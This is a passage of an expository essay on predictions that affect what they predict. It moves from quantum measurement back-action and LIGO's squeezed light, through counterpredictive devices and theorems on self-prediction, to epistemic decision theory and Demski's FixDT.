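One of Ozawa's own examples, an interaction between two beams of light whose "quadratures" behave like position and momentum, shows how both theorems can be true. The probe ends up with an exact copy of the object's position, while the object's momentum is replaced by the probe's original momentum with its sign reversed. If both momenta have a limited spread beforehand, the change is finite. But a testing laboratory could send in objects with ever larger momenta, and the disturbance would grow without limit. In *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013), Ozawa objects that such models have zero error and finite disturbance in *every* state. That is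 right, but there is still no finite limit that covers all states. Busch and colleagues' theorem requires only that an error-free position measurement have an infinite worst-case disturbance.

The neutron and photon experiments could not have refuted this theorem, which is about position and momentum. A spin component that is always +1 or −1 can change by at most 2, so when another component is measured with zero error, the product of error and disturbance is zero. In the neutron experiment, the first device at 90° measured spin along y instead of x, yet its results had exactly the right distribution, because neutrons prepared along z give +1 and −1 equally often along both. Ozawa's definition still gives an error of 1.41. Busch and colleagues would detect the fault by testing the device on neutrons with a known spin along x.

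What Heisenberg meant is still an open question. Busch, Lahti and Werner (2014), in *Comment on "Experimental Test of Error-Disturbance Uncertainty Relations by Weak Measurement"*, point out that he never stated his relation precisely enough to prove. A preprint, *Proof of Heisenberg's Error-Disturbance Relation for Individual Measurements* (2026), argues that by "error" he meant the uncertainty in the position just after the measurement, and offers a proof on that reading. For an experimenter, Ozawa's relation is more informative about a known state, while Busch and colleagues' relation is the one to use for an instrument that has to work on any state.

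### The standard quantum limit

A momentum kick matters even to someone who only cares about position, because momentum carries the object somewhere else. Suppose an experimenter reads the position of a free mass m with precision σ and wants to know where it will be after a time τ. The reading makes the momentum uncertain by at least ħ/2σ, and so the velocity by ħ/2mσ. After a time τ this has added ħτ/2mσ to the uncertainty in position. If the reading error and the kick are independent, their squares add:

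(Δx)² = σ² + (ħτ/2mσ)²

The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at σ = √(ħτ/2m), which gives

Δx = √(ħτ/m).

This is the *standard quantum limit*. For a mass of 40 kg and a time of 10 milliseconds, it is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres, roughly a ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton. The later uncertainty is smallest when the reading is precise to 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁹ metres. A reading ten times as precise would raise the later uncertainty to 1.15 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about seven times the limit.

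In the 1970s and 1980s, physicists argued about whether the standard quantum limit applied to gravitational-wave detectors, which look for tiny movements of heavy mirrors. Ozawa recounts that Vladimir Braginsky, Carlton Caves and others said it did, while Horace Yuen proposed a way around it. The derivation of the limit assumes that the reading error and the kick are independent. Without that assumption, the formula has another term, (2τ/m) times the covariance of position and momentum, which can be negative. Yuen's idea was to leave the mass in a "contractive" state, in which positions further ahead go with lower velocities, so that the spread in position shrinks for a while. The standard quantum limit therefore applies to measurements without such correlations, and is less fundamental than the uncertainty relations.

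### Keeping the disturbance out of the variable that matters

An experimenter can also measure a variable that the disturbance does not affect. Measuring the momentum of a free mass disturbs its position, but its position does not affect its later momentum, so a second measurement gives the same momentum as the first. Physicists call this a *quantum non-demolition* or *back-action-evading* measurement.

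Ozawa describes an optical version in which an amplifier couples two beams of light, a signal and a probe. Each beam has two quadratures, X and Y, with a bound of 1/4 on the product of error and disturbance. The amplifier adds G times the signal's X to the probe's X, where G is the gain. The signal's X doesn't change, and all the disturbance falls on its Y. If the probe starts in its vacuum state, the error in X is 1/(2G) and the disturbance to Y is G/2. A gain of 10 gives an error of 0.05 and a disturbance of 5, and the product is still 1/4. The back-action is no smaller, but it doesn't matter to someone who needs only X.

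Gravitational-wave researchers use "non-demolition" more loosely, for any measurement with quantum noise below the standard quantum limit. Detectors that make such measurements can still disturb the position they measure, but they use correlations to get below the limit.

### Squeezed light in LIGO

The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) in the United States compares the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms by bouncing laser light between 40 kg mirrors. Quantum noise affects it in two ways. Photons arrive at the detector irregularly, which makes the reading imprecise (*shot noise*). They also push on the mirrors irregularly (*radiation-pressure noise*), and this is the back-action. In a simplified model without losses, the power of the quantum noise is

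S = ½ S_SQL (K + 1/K),

where S_SQL is the noise at the standard quantum limit and K measures how strongly the light and the mirrors interact. The K term is the back-action and 1/K is the imprecision. More laser power increases K, so it reduces one noise and increases the other. K + 1/K is never less than 2, which means that changing the power alone cannot get below the limit.

But both noises come from the same source, vacuum fluctuations that enter through the detector's output port. These fluctuations shake the mirrors and also appear in the light used to measure the mirrors' positions. The measurement error therefore carries some information about the disturbance to the mirrors, and the right input can make the two partly cancel. LIGO does this by injecting *squeezed vacuum*, which has smaller fluctuations in one quadrature and larger ones in the other. The "squeezing angle" determines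 which combination of quadratures has the smaller fluctuations.

In *Quantum correlations between the light and kilogram-mass mirrors of LIGO*, Yu, McCuller and colleagues (2020) tried this at the Livingston detector with 200 kilowatts of light in each arm. At a squeezing angle of 35°, the quantum noise near 40 Hz fell to about 70% of the standard quantum limit in amplitude, or 3 decibels below it. Changing the angle raised and lowered the radiation-pressure noise, which showed that quantum fluctuations of light were moving the 40 kg mirrors at room temperature. Earlier experiments that beat the limit had used cooled objects weighing nanograms or less.

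A fixed squeezing angle helps only in a narrow band, and in 2020 it made the detector less sensitive overall. LIGO then added a 300-metre filter cavity, a pair of mirrors that rotates the squeezing angle by a different amount at each frequency. In *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector*, Jia, Xu and colleagues (2024) found quantum noise up to 3 decibels below the limit between 35 and 75 Hz, in the configuration LIGO uses for astronomical observations. At kilohertz frequencies the improvement was 5.6 decibels, which cuts the noise amplitude almost in half. The cavity worked less well than the simple theory predicts because its designers had expected the two kinds of quantum noise to be equal at about 59 Hz, but they were equal at 37 Hz.

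In both experiments, ordinary noise hid the result. In the 2020 reference measurement, quantum noise made up only 28% of the total noise power at 40 Hz. In 2024, ordinary noise had about twice the amplitude of quantum noise below 100 Hz. The researchers estimated the ordinary noise with the squeezing off and subtracted it from measurements with the squeezing on. This works only if the ordinary noise stays the same, so they alternated between squeezing on and off and checked their model at several squeezing angles, 11 of them in 2024. The agreement across those angles is good evidence for the result, but LIGO's total noise was still above the standard quantum limit.

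Lost light limits further noise reduction, because ordinary vacuum fluctuations replace it. If a quarter of the light is lost, even perfect squeezing cannot reduce the noise by more than 6 decibels. *Transverse Mode Control in Quantum Enhanced Interferometers* (2023) reports reductions of about 6 decibels in working detectors and 15 decibels in the best table-top experiments. *Quantum noise reduction schemes for KAGRA post-O5 upgrade* (2026) considers several alternatives to the filter cavity for the Japanese detector KAGRA, but gravitational-wave detectors have so far adopted only the cavity.

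### How far the comparison with forecasts goes

Quantum back-action, like the cooling caused by a thermometer, does not depend on what anyone believes. Light pushes LIGO's mirrors whether or not anyone looks at the data, and the size of the push depends on the laser and the squeezing of the light. A forecast of a bank run, by contrast, affects the bank through people's responses to what the forecast says.

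The probability of a quantum result does not depend on the probability anyone announces, so quantum measurement has no counterpart to the reaction function of a forecast. Some quantum measurements still look self-fulfilling. The first device in the neutron experiment leaves each neutron in a state that matches the result, so an immediate repeat would give the same answer. But a neutron measured as "down" would still be down if the experimenter had expected "up", or had written "up" in the notebook by mistake.

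The mathematics does not apply to social forecasts either. No experimental design can remove the ħ/2 from the uncertainty relations, but a forecast may have no effect on its subject. Quantum mechanics therefore gives no reason to think that social forecasts must disturb their subject, and a pollster cannot use it to predict how far a poll will move voters.

Some interpretations of quantum mechanics give observers a larger role. Gonda and colleagues mention participatory and relational approaches, which describe knowledge from within the physical world. In relational quantum mechanics, a result is a fact relative to the system that interacted with the object, and that system can be a stone or a physicist. QBism treats a quantum state as one agent's degrees of belief, and a measurement as an action by that agent that helps bring about something new. Eugene Wigner suggested in the 1960s that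 an outcome becomes definite only when a conscious being learns of it. If any of these views is right, observers matter more to physics than the account of LIGO's mirrors suggests, and the choice of what to measure may matter a great deal. But none of these views implies that expecting a particular outcome makes it more likely.

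## Predicting a system that can read the prediction, including oneself

Some systems, unlike a neutron, can receive a prediction about themselves and respond to it. Even a very simple one can make every prediction it receives false.

### A device that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light will come on next, and the box turns on the other one. This *counterpredictive device* is easy to build, and nothing in it is random.

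| Prediction entered | Red light comes on | Green light comes on |
|---|---|---|
| "Red" | Prediction correct: never happens | Prediction wrong: always happens |
| "Green" | Prediction wrong: always happens | Prediction correct: never happens |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and the result always falls off it. Knowing more about the circuit would not help, because the predictor already knows exactly how the box works. An outsider who watches the predictor enter "red", without revealing a prediction of their own, knows that the green light will come on.

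Let p be the announced probability of green. If the box accepts only p = 0 or p = 1, its reaction function is f(0) = 1 and f(1) = 0, which has no fixed point.

Few response rules make every prediction wrong. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, also consider a "fatalist" device that does whatever anyone predicts, so that every prediction is correct. They regard it as an exception and expect that a prediction that affects its own target will generally have no correct value. But a box with two lights can follow only four rules: show the predicted color, show the other color, always show red or always show green. All but the second allow at least one correct prediction. The problem arises with targets that want to defy predictions or were designed to.

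### Popper and MacKay on knowing one's own future

In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a classical machine could not predict all its own future states. As Rummens and Cuypers summarise two of his arguments, a machine that describes the whole world must also describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself to do this accurately.

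Popper's other argument uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which imply that a sufficiently powerful consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone will ask the machine tomorrow whether the information it then holds is consistent. Popper argued that the machine cannot work out today whether it will be able to answer. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build a machine that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and that this machine could easily predict its own response.

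Popper also connected predicting others with predicting oneself. Takács explains in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that once the target has information about the predictor, the target's behavior depends partly on the predictor's. To foresee which light will come on, the predictor has to foresee its own entry. Popper concluded that the universe itself is indeterministic, a much stronger claim than that some predictions are impossible.

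In *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay considered a subject who has no wish to defy anyone. Suppose a scientist examines Anna's brain and works out that she will order tea. The scientist has described her brain as it is before she believes "I will order tea". Forming that belief would change her brain, so the description would be out of date and she might order coffee.

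The scientist could allow for this and find a prediction that would be correct if Anna believed it. But she would not be mistaken to disbelieve it, because disbelief would put her brain in a different state from the one the scientist used in the calculation. MacKay concluded that there is no complete prediction of her choice that she would be right to believe and wrong to disbelieve, and that the choice is "logically indeterminate" until she makes it.

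Rummens and Cuypers object to the idea of truth behind this conclusion. MacKay counts a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the subject heard and believed it. But what people do often depends on what others tell them. If the scientist predicts that Anna will order tea, says nothing to her, and she orders tea, the prediction was true, even if telling her would have made it false.

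### Scriven's defier and the time needed to compute

The red and green box has to receive the prediction in order to falsify it, but Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a clever enough person can defy even a prediction that nobody reveals. The person in his argument values being unpredictable more than any difference in value between the options. If one option is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 4, surprising the predictor has to be worth more than 6. The person also knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it, so he can reconstruct the prediction and do something else.

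Scriven concluded that the predictor cannot reach any justified prediction, even a private one: "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." The subject could also choose at random, but with n options his choice would match the prediction one time in n on average. If he can reproduce the prediction and then do something else, he will always defeat it.

The subject cannot always defy every predictor. A predictor with data or a skill that the subject does not know about can succeed as long as that stays secret. A third person who knows the prediction can also foresee the defiance, unless the subject knows what this person knows and wants to defy that person too. With two options, he cannot defy two people who predict different acts. In general, with n options, he can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors.

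A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in this argument. The predictor has to work out what the subject will do, including the subject's calculations, while the subject has to repeat the predictor's. Scriven assumes that both have enough time to finish, but the time each needs depends on how much the other uses.

Suppose, for example, that the predictor and the subject each need to compute for one second longer than the other. If the subject spends 10 seconds, the predictor needs 11, but then the subject needs 12. No pair of times lets both finish. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is correct, because the subject never learns what to defy. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

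This leaves two weaker claims: that for any subject there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and that for any predictor there could be a subject with enough computing power to escape. Scriven needed a single subject who could escape *every* predictor. Lewis and Richardson considered a subject with unlimited time, who could delay his choice until he had copied the prediction. But a predictor with unlimited time could also wait, and unless Scriven's premise is true, neither would ever stop.

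Their reply works against Scriven's version but not against the box, which only has to read one word. That takes almost no computing, and the box doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Rummens and Cuypers also require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a fixed time before the act, which leaves the target time to react, so a faster computer doesn't help the predictor. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help either, because the box responds to whichever prediction the predictor finally enters.

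### What follows for determinism

Scriven took his argument to refute determinism in the sense of "inferential predictability in principle". Rummens and Cuypers think he confused two kinds of predictability. In a deterministic world, the laws and an earlier state of the universe, U₀, fix both the announced prediction P and the later act A. An observer outside the universe, whose prediction P\* has no effects inside it, faces three equations:

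P = g(U₀), A = h(U₀), P\* = A.

The observer has three equations in three unknowns, P, A and P\*, and can always solve them. A predictor inside the universe has to satisfy P = A instead of P\* = A, which leaves three equations but only two unknowns, P and A. The first two equations already fix both, and nothing guarantees that they will be equal. With the box, A is always "not P", so P and A are never equal.

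The paradox therefore shows that determinism does not guarantee that someone inside the world can announce the future correctly, not that the future is open. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and argues that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is right if "predictable" means that the laws and the initial state imply what will happen, but not if it means that a predictor can always tell the target correctly what it will do.

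Ismael asks why a predictor inside the world should have enough information to begin with. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows every force and the position of every object, and so can calculate the whole future. Even in Newton's physics, one more object could change the result, so such an intelligence would need to know that its list of objects was complete, which no collection of local observations establishes.

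Relativity adds another obstacle, because the predictor cannot yet know about some things that could affect the outcome. Suppose the box will turn on a light in ten minutes. Light that left the Sun five minutes ago has not reached the predictor, because the journey takes just over eight minutes, but it will reach the box before the ten minutes end.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, objects that the predictor doesn't need knowledge. It might correctly *guess* that its list is complete. If it also has the right laws and calculates correctly, its prediction ought to be true, yet the box will still falsify it. Dorst proposes that laws of nature only summarize everything that ever happens, including what the box does. The predictor must then have the laws wrong, because no true summary could have led it to a false prediction. This solution works only if the future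 does not yet exist, a condition Dorst accepts.

A less drastic answer may be available. The complete state of the world includes the predictor and its connection to the box. If the predictor must enter whatever it calculates, it cannot calculate correctly and then make an entry, because either entry would be wrong. If it instead enters "red" by default whenever it finds no consistent entry, it can correctly calculate that the green light will come on, but it still cannot enter "green". *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* makes the same point about a predictor that stores the right answer in its memory. The stored answer is a physical state inside the world, and it is correct unless the predictor reveals it. Dorst would still want to know why the encounter he describes is impossible, but a predictor can fail even when it knows the right answer.

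*The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* is a reply to the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, who traces every case of the paradox to undecidability, meaning that no procedure could determine the answer. The default rule counts against his view because everyone involved can work out what will happen. Takács agrees with Gijsbers and objects that Rummens and Cuypers leave out the case where the predictor and target are the same.

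Ismael does discuss that case, in response to the physicist Seth Lloyd. Lloyd argued that people cannot in general predict their own decisions using less computation than it takes to make them. Ismael replies that a quicker method would not remove the difficulty, because a person who learned the result could still decide otherwise. Two theorems give more exact limits on what a system can know about itself, and neither requires the system to try to defy a prediction.

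### Breuer's theorem on measuring from inside

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can tell apart all the present states of a system that contains the observer. Suppose a sealed room contains only a lamp, which is on or off, and a notebook, which is open at page A or page B. The room has four possible states, and the observer uses the notebook's open page to record which one it is in.

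The proof assumes that the observer is only part of the system, so the whole can differ while the observer stays the same, as in "page A, lamp on" and "page A, lamp off". It also assumes consistency, meaning that a record that identifies a state of the whole room must itself be part of that state, so page A cannot mean "page B, lamp on".

Suppose some record identifies "page A, lamp on" exactly. By consistency, that record is page A. Any record that identifies "page A, lamp off" exactly must also be page A. But page A cannot mean both that the lamp is on and that it is off, so at least one of these states has no record that identifies it exactly.

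For this room, counting is enough, because two pages cannot label four states. Breuer's argument also covers infinite systems, where a part can have as many states as the whole. It applies to classical and quantum physics, whether or not the laws are deterministic.

The theorem still allows a good deal of self-knowledge. If a mechanism always turns the notebook to page A when the lamp is on and to page B when it is off, the page reveals the state of the entire room, because the mechanism rules out the other two combinations of lamp and page. If the mechanism broke, the notebook could not show that it had, but someone outside the room could see it. The theorem also applies only to the room's state at the time of the record, so it does not prevent an observer from working out later what that state was.

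### Wolpert's theorem on inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, treats observation, prediction and memory as the same kind of task, answering questions about the world correctly. Each possible history of the universe contains both a device's setup, including the question it is asked, and its answer, "yes" or "no". The device can *infer* a feature of that history, such as tomorrow's weather, if, for each value the feature could have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to whether the feature has that value.

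The device does not have to understand or calculate anything, as long as its answer is right in every possible history with that setup. Even under this weak requirement, no device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?" If the device answers "yes", its answer is not "no", so it is wrong. If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes", so it is wrong again. Like the box, it would have to satisfy Y = not-Y.

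*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) calls this the first demon theorem, after Laplace's intelligence. A second demon could infer what the first one cannot, but another theorem shows that two devices cannot each infer the other's answer if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. For example, suppose device 1 is asked whether device 2's answer is yes, and device 2 is asked whether device 1's answer is no. They cannot both be correct, because device 1 is correct only if the two answers are the same, and device 2 is correct only if they differ.

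Wolpert compares these results to Alan Turing's halting theorem, which shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing's proof constructs a program that runs the supposed tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. Wolpert's theorems do not depend on the laws of physics, and they hold in a finite universe and for devices more powerful than any computer. But they assume that the device's answer is part of the world the question is about, that the device can give either answer, and, for the theorem about two devices, that the devices' setups are independent.

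The theorems don't prevent a device that cannot answer one question about its own output from predicting every eclipse and every election. It also cannot get some questions about its output wrong. If someone asks it "Is your answer yes?", both "yes" and "no" are correct. Ismael thinks that people are in a similar position when they predict their own decisions.

### Predicting a target that can react

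Most predictions avoid these problems because their targets barely respond to being predicted. An astronomer's computer exerts a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but Rummens and Cuypers point out that the pull is far too weak to affect the prediction.

If the target can react to a prediction, the simplest remedy is to hide the prediction from it, for example in an envelope that stays sealed until after the act. The predictor must also avoid revealing the prediction by acting on it. Scriven describes an insurance agent who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. The predictor would also have to hide the data from someone as well informed as Scriven's subject.

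Another remedy is to make a conditional prediction instead of predicting an act. "If someone enters 'red', the green light will come on" is true of the box, and remains true if everyone knows it, because the box responds only to predictions about which light will come on. People are less reliable, since someone who hears "You always do the opposite of what I predict" may do what you predict just to prove you wrong. But their defiance often depends on conditions too. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people may go against a prediction when they learn that the predictor wants to manipulate them. A predictor who knows this can forecast what they will do if they discover the motive and what they will do if they don't.

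The predictor can also announce a probability. Suppose a new box reads the announced probability of green, p, and turns on the green light with probability 1 − p. Green still becomes less likely as p rises, but an announcement of 0.5 is correct. If the box instead always shows green when p is below 0.5 and red otherwise, no announcement is correct. The table compares these two boxes with a third, whose probability of showing green falls from 1 to 0 as p rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

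| Announced probability of green | Gradual response | Steep response | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.490 | 0.510 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.510 | 0.490 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing a probability helps because it gives the predictor values between "no" and "yes", and a reaction function without jumps always has a fixed point. The abrupt switch has no fixed point because it jumps over the value where one would have been. With the steep response, a correct announcement exists but is hard to make accurately enough, because an error of 0.005 in the announcement changes the true probability by 0.25.

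Scriven thought that his subject could defy statistical predictions as easily as predictions of single acts. If the predictor announces that the subject will choose from the first half of his options r% of the time, the subject can do so (100 − r)% of the time instead. But this rule makes a prediction of 50% correct. To defy every percentage, the subject would need a rule under which the frequency of his choices jumps at some point, such as always choosing from the first half when the announced percentage is 50 or less, and never when it is higher.

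## Deciding what to believe when confidence affects the outcome

A belief that nobody announces can still affect whether it comes true, as with the anxious student's forecast of failure. The philosopher William James described a climber in the Alps who can escape only by a dangerous leap he has never tried. If he is confident, he will probably make it, and if he doubts himself, he will probably fall. Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* quotes James's advice: "Believe, and you shall be right, for you shall save yourself." James added that a climber who believes he will fail will also be right, because he will fall to his death.

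The climber clearly has a practical reason to be confident. It is less clear what he should believe if he only wants to be right, because his chance of success depends on what he believes.

### Leap, Promotion and Imps

The philosopher Hilary Greaves put exact numbers on problems like this in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). Konek and Levinstein analyse three of her cases in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Each is about a person's *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

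In Leap, Bob is about to jump over a chasm. If his credence that he will succeed is x, his chance of success is also x. The reaction function is f(x) = x, so every credence is a fixed point. In Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers people without confidence, and she cannot hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance is 1 − x, and the only fixed point is 0.5.

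Suppose that Bob and Alice want their beliefs to be as accurate as possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Bob adopts credence y, he succeeds with probability y and has an error of (1 − y)², or fails with probability 1 − y and has an error of y². His expected error is

y(1 − y)² + (1 − y)y² = y(1 − y).

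Bob's expected error is 0.25 at a credence of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at both 0 and 1. To minimize it, he should make himself certain either that he will fall or that he will succeed, and both are equally good by this measure. A forecaster whose pay depends on such a score has a similar incentive. Alice's expected error is (1 − y)³ + y³, which is smallest at y = 0.5.

Bob would at least be right at either extreme. In the Imps case, the same advice leads to an obviously false belief. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out to play with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. Emily also needs a credence about whether each of the ten will come out, and the best she can do is match their chances.

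| Credence that the first child is there | Chance that each of the ten comes out | Error about the first child | Expected error about the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Emily minimises her total error by being certain that there is no child in front of her, even though she can see one. This adds an error of 1 but makes the other ten children perfectly predictable. With four children in the summerhouse, the false belief and the true one would give the same total error, and with five or more the false belief gives less. Other measures of inaccuracy change these numbers, but Konek and Levinstein point out that a similar case exists for every measure. Joyce and Brian Weatherson note that Imps is the only one of Greaves's five cases that is a problem for every theory of this type that Greaves considers.

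### Matching the world or changing it

Konek and Levinstein reply that an action is good if it makes the world match what someone wants, but a belief is good if it matches the world. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. Konek and Levinstein borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when his list says butter, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in her record, which, like a belief, is supposed to match what happened.

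So Konek and Levinstein separate the act of adopting a belief from the state of having it. Taking the bribe may be the best act for someone who cares only about accuracy. But her beliefs are irrational if, given what she knows, she should expect different beliefs to describe her world more accurately.

If Emily takes the bribe, she fails this test. She knows that the first child is there and that the other ten will certainly come out, so a credence of 1 about all eleven would describe her world perfectly. Adopting those credences would change the world, because each of the ten would then come out only half the time. That matters when she evaluates the act of adopting them, but her present beliefs still misdescribe the world she is in. If she instead believes what she sees and gives each of the ten a credence of 0.5, no other description looks better to her.

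In Leap and Promotion, a credence passes the test if and only if it is a fixed point. Bob may have any credence. If Alice has a credence of 0.2, her chance is 0.8, so she should think that 0.8 describes her situation better. If she has a credence of 0.8, she should prefer 0.2. She is satisfied with her credence only if it is 0.5.

Konek and Levinstein accept that this leaves Emily with an expected error of 2.5 when she could have had 1. They compare Emily's bribe to giving your partner socks along with a pill that makes her want socks. The pill guarantees that the present matches her wishes, but this is not a good way to choose presents. The comparison makes their verdict attractive, but someone whose only goal is accuracy could still ask why it matters how beliefs come to match the facts.

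Carr agrees that it isn't rational to choose beliefs because holding them would make them accurate, but denies that the aim of accuracy can explain why. The standard formula for expected accuracy, which Konek and Levinstein's test also uses, scores credences in worlds where nobody holds them. For example, the credences that perfectly describe bribed Emily's world would stop doing so if she adopted them. Carr thinks the formula gives sensible answers, but that philosophers still need to justify it as something other than a means of getting closer to the truth.

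### What the evidence supports

Carr's own example has the same structure as Leap. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you can do it. Suppose you had already decided to have a credence of 0.5 if you learned this. The usual Bayesian update then gives 0.5, whereas maximising accuracy requires 0 or 1.

Carr gives three reasons why the evidence permits an intermediate credence. First, you might have good evidence, perhaps from brain scans, that you tend to remain unsure in such situations. Second, the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, which makes a credence of 0.5 a natural response. Third, it would be strange if the same evidence supported being certain of success and being certain of failure, but nothing in between.

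These arguments show that evidence does not force the climber to an extreme, but not that it forces him to 0.5. On Konek and Levinstein's account, he is free to choose. Another of Carr's examples suggests that evidence may not support a credence even if it would match the chance once you held it. Suppose you learn that the chance of some event will be 0.5 above or below your credence, unless your credence is exactly 0.79, in which case the chance is also 0.79. Only a credence of 0.79 would match the chance, but Carr sees no reason to think that the evidence supports the event to that degree. The only advantage of a fixed point may be that your credence matches the chance.

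### Caie's argument for incoherent credences

Some cases have no fixed point. In Carr's version of an argument by Michael Caie (2013), you will succeed at the handstand if and only if your credence that you will succeed is 0.5 or less. The outcome switches abruptly, as it does in the case where every announced probability is wrong, but here it depends on a private belief.

Normally, credences in an event and in its opposite should add up to 1. Caie argues that breaking this rule can make your credences more accurate. In a case where having a credence of 0.5 in success means you will succeed, the most accurate credence in failure is 0. The total squared error of this pair is 0.25 + 0 = 0.25. The best pair that adds up to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Caie concludes that incoherent credences are sometimes rational.

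A well-known theorem by Joyce seems to say the opposite, that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens. Here, 0.75 and 0.25 are closer to the truth than 0.5 and 0:

| Credences in success and failure | Error if you succeed | Error if you fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

However, someone who adopted 0.75 would fail and have an error of 1.125. The theorem compares the two pairs in the same world, while Caie compares each pair in the world it would produce.

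Carr describes Joyce as replying that adopting the incoherent credences may be good advice even though the resulting state is irrational. Similarly, if a reliable predictor rewards people who are going to choose irrationally, taking a pill that makes you one of them may be sensible, but your later choice is still irrational. Konek and Levinstein consider a version of Promotion in which Alice is certain to get the job if her credence is below 0.5 and certain not to get it otherwise. They conclude that no credence would be rational for her, because some situations can make rationality impossible.

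Carr thinks cases without a fixed point are poor tests because every answer to them is unattractive. Leap and the handstand are better tests, since uncertainty there seems reasonable but the rule of maximising accuracy forbids it.

### Velleman on intentions

David Velleman defended a freedom like the climber's in *Epistemic Freedom* (1989). On his view, an intention is a kind of self-fulfilling belief. Someone who decides to take the train comes to believe she will take it, and this belief leads her to do so. She had no evidence beforehand that she would take the train rather than the bus. But the point of requiring evidence is to keep beliefs true, and she knows that either belief would come true if she adopted it. Velleman concludes that she may believe whichever she prefers.

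The usual objection to Velleman's view is that it permits wishful thinking. Carr mentions Selim Berker's case of a patient who will recover if she believes she will, although 80% of people with her illness do not. Berker finds it implausible that she is required to believe it. This is a good objection to a duty to adopt self-fulfilling beliefs, but Velleman claims only that they are permitted. He also requires the believer to have evidence, and to know from it that the belief would make itself true, which ordinary wishful thinking does not require. A harder problem for him is that people seem able to intend things they doubt they will do, such as buying milk on the way home when they often forget.

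### FixDT

*FixDT* (short for "fixed-point decision theory"), an essay by Abram Demski, turns a similar idea into a decision procedure. Demski credits much of the idea to Scott Garrabrant and other colleagues.

The agent starts with a map, b, instead of a probability. This map is the reaction function as the agent sees it, extended to whole sets of probabilities. The agent thinks that if it adopted p, b(p) would be correct. The *epistemic constraint* requires the agent to settle on a fixed point of b. If there are several, the *instrumental constraint* requires it to choose the one under which its expected utility is highest.

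An agent's wishes influence its beliefs only when more than one belief would be correct. In Leap, every credence satisfies the epistemic constraint, so Bob, who wants to survive, should be certain that he will succeed. Alice has to settle on 0.5 however much she wants the promotion, because no other credence satisfies the constraint. Emily's map gives the child on the grass a probability of 1 whatever she believes, so the only fixed point is 1 for that child and 0.5 for each of the others. She therefore cannot take the bribe, even if accuracy is all she cares about.

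Demski suggests requiring b to be continuous, which guarantees at least one fixed point. This rules out maps with a sudden jump, like the boss who promotes Alice only if her credence is below 0.5. Such a boss could exist, but Demski says that b represents how the agent sees the connection, not the connection itself, and that continuity can be thought of as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. The agent can approximate the jump with a steep slope, which has a fixed point close to 0.5. The procedure then has a solution, but the real boss would still prove Alice wrong.

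Demski also considers whether choosing beliefs could replace choosing actions. An engineer could connect a robot's motor to the robot's own probability that the motor will start. If the motor starts at one fixed point and not at another, the robot chooses between them by choosing what to believe, which is close to Velleman's account of intention. In this setup, "actions" are just the parts of the world that respond to the agent's probabilities.

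### Learning what one controls

A robot like this would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it could. The robot sees what happens, but not how likely that outcome would have been if it had believed something else.

Suppose the motor starts with the probability that the robot assigns to its starting, so the true map is f(p) = p. The robot gives half its weight to this hypothesis and half to a false one, g(p) = p/2. Its overall map is b(p) = 0.75p, whose only fixed point is 0. The robot therefore expects the motor to stay off, and it does. Both hypotheses predicted this, so neither gains weight, and the robot never discovers that it could have started the motor.

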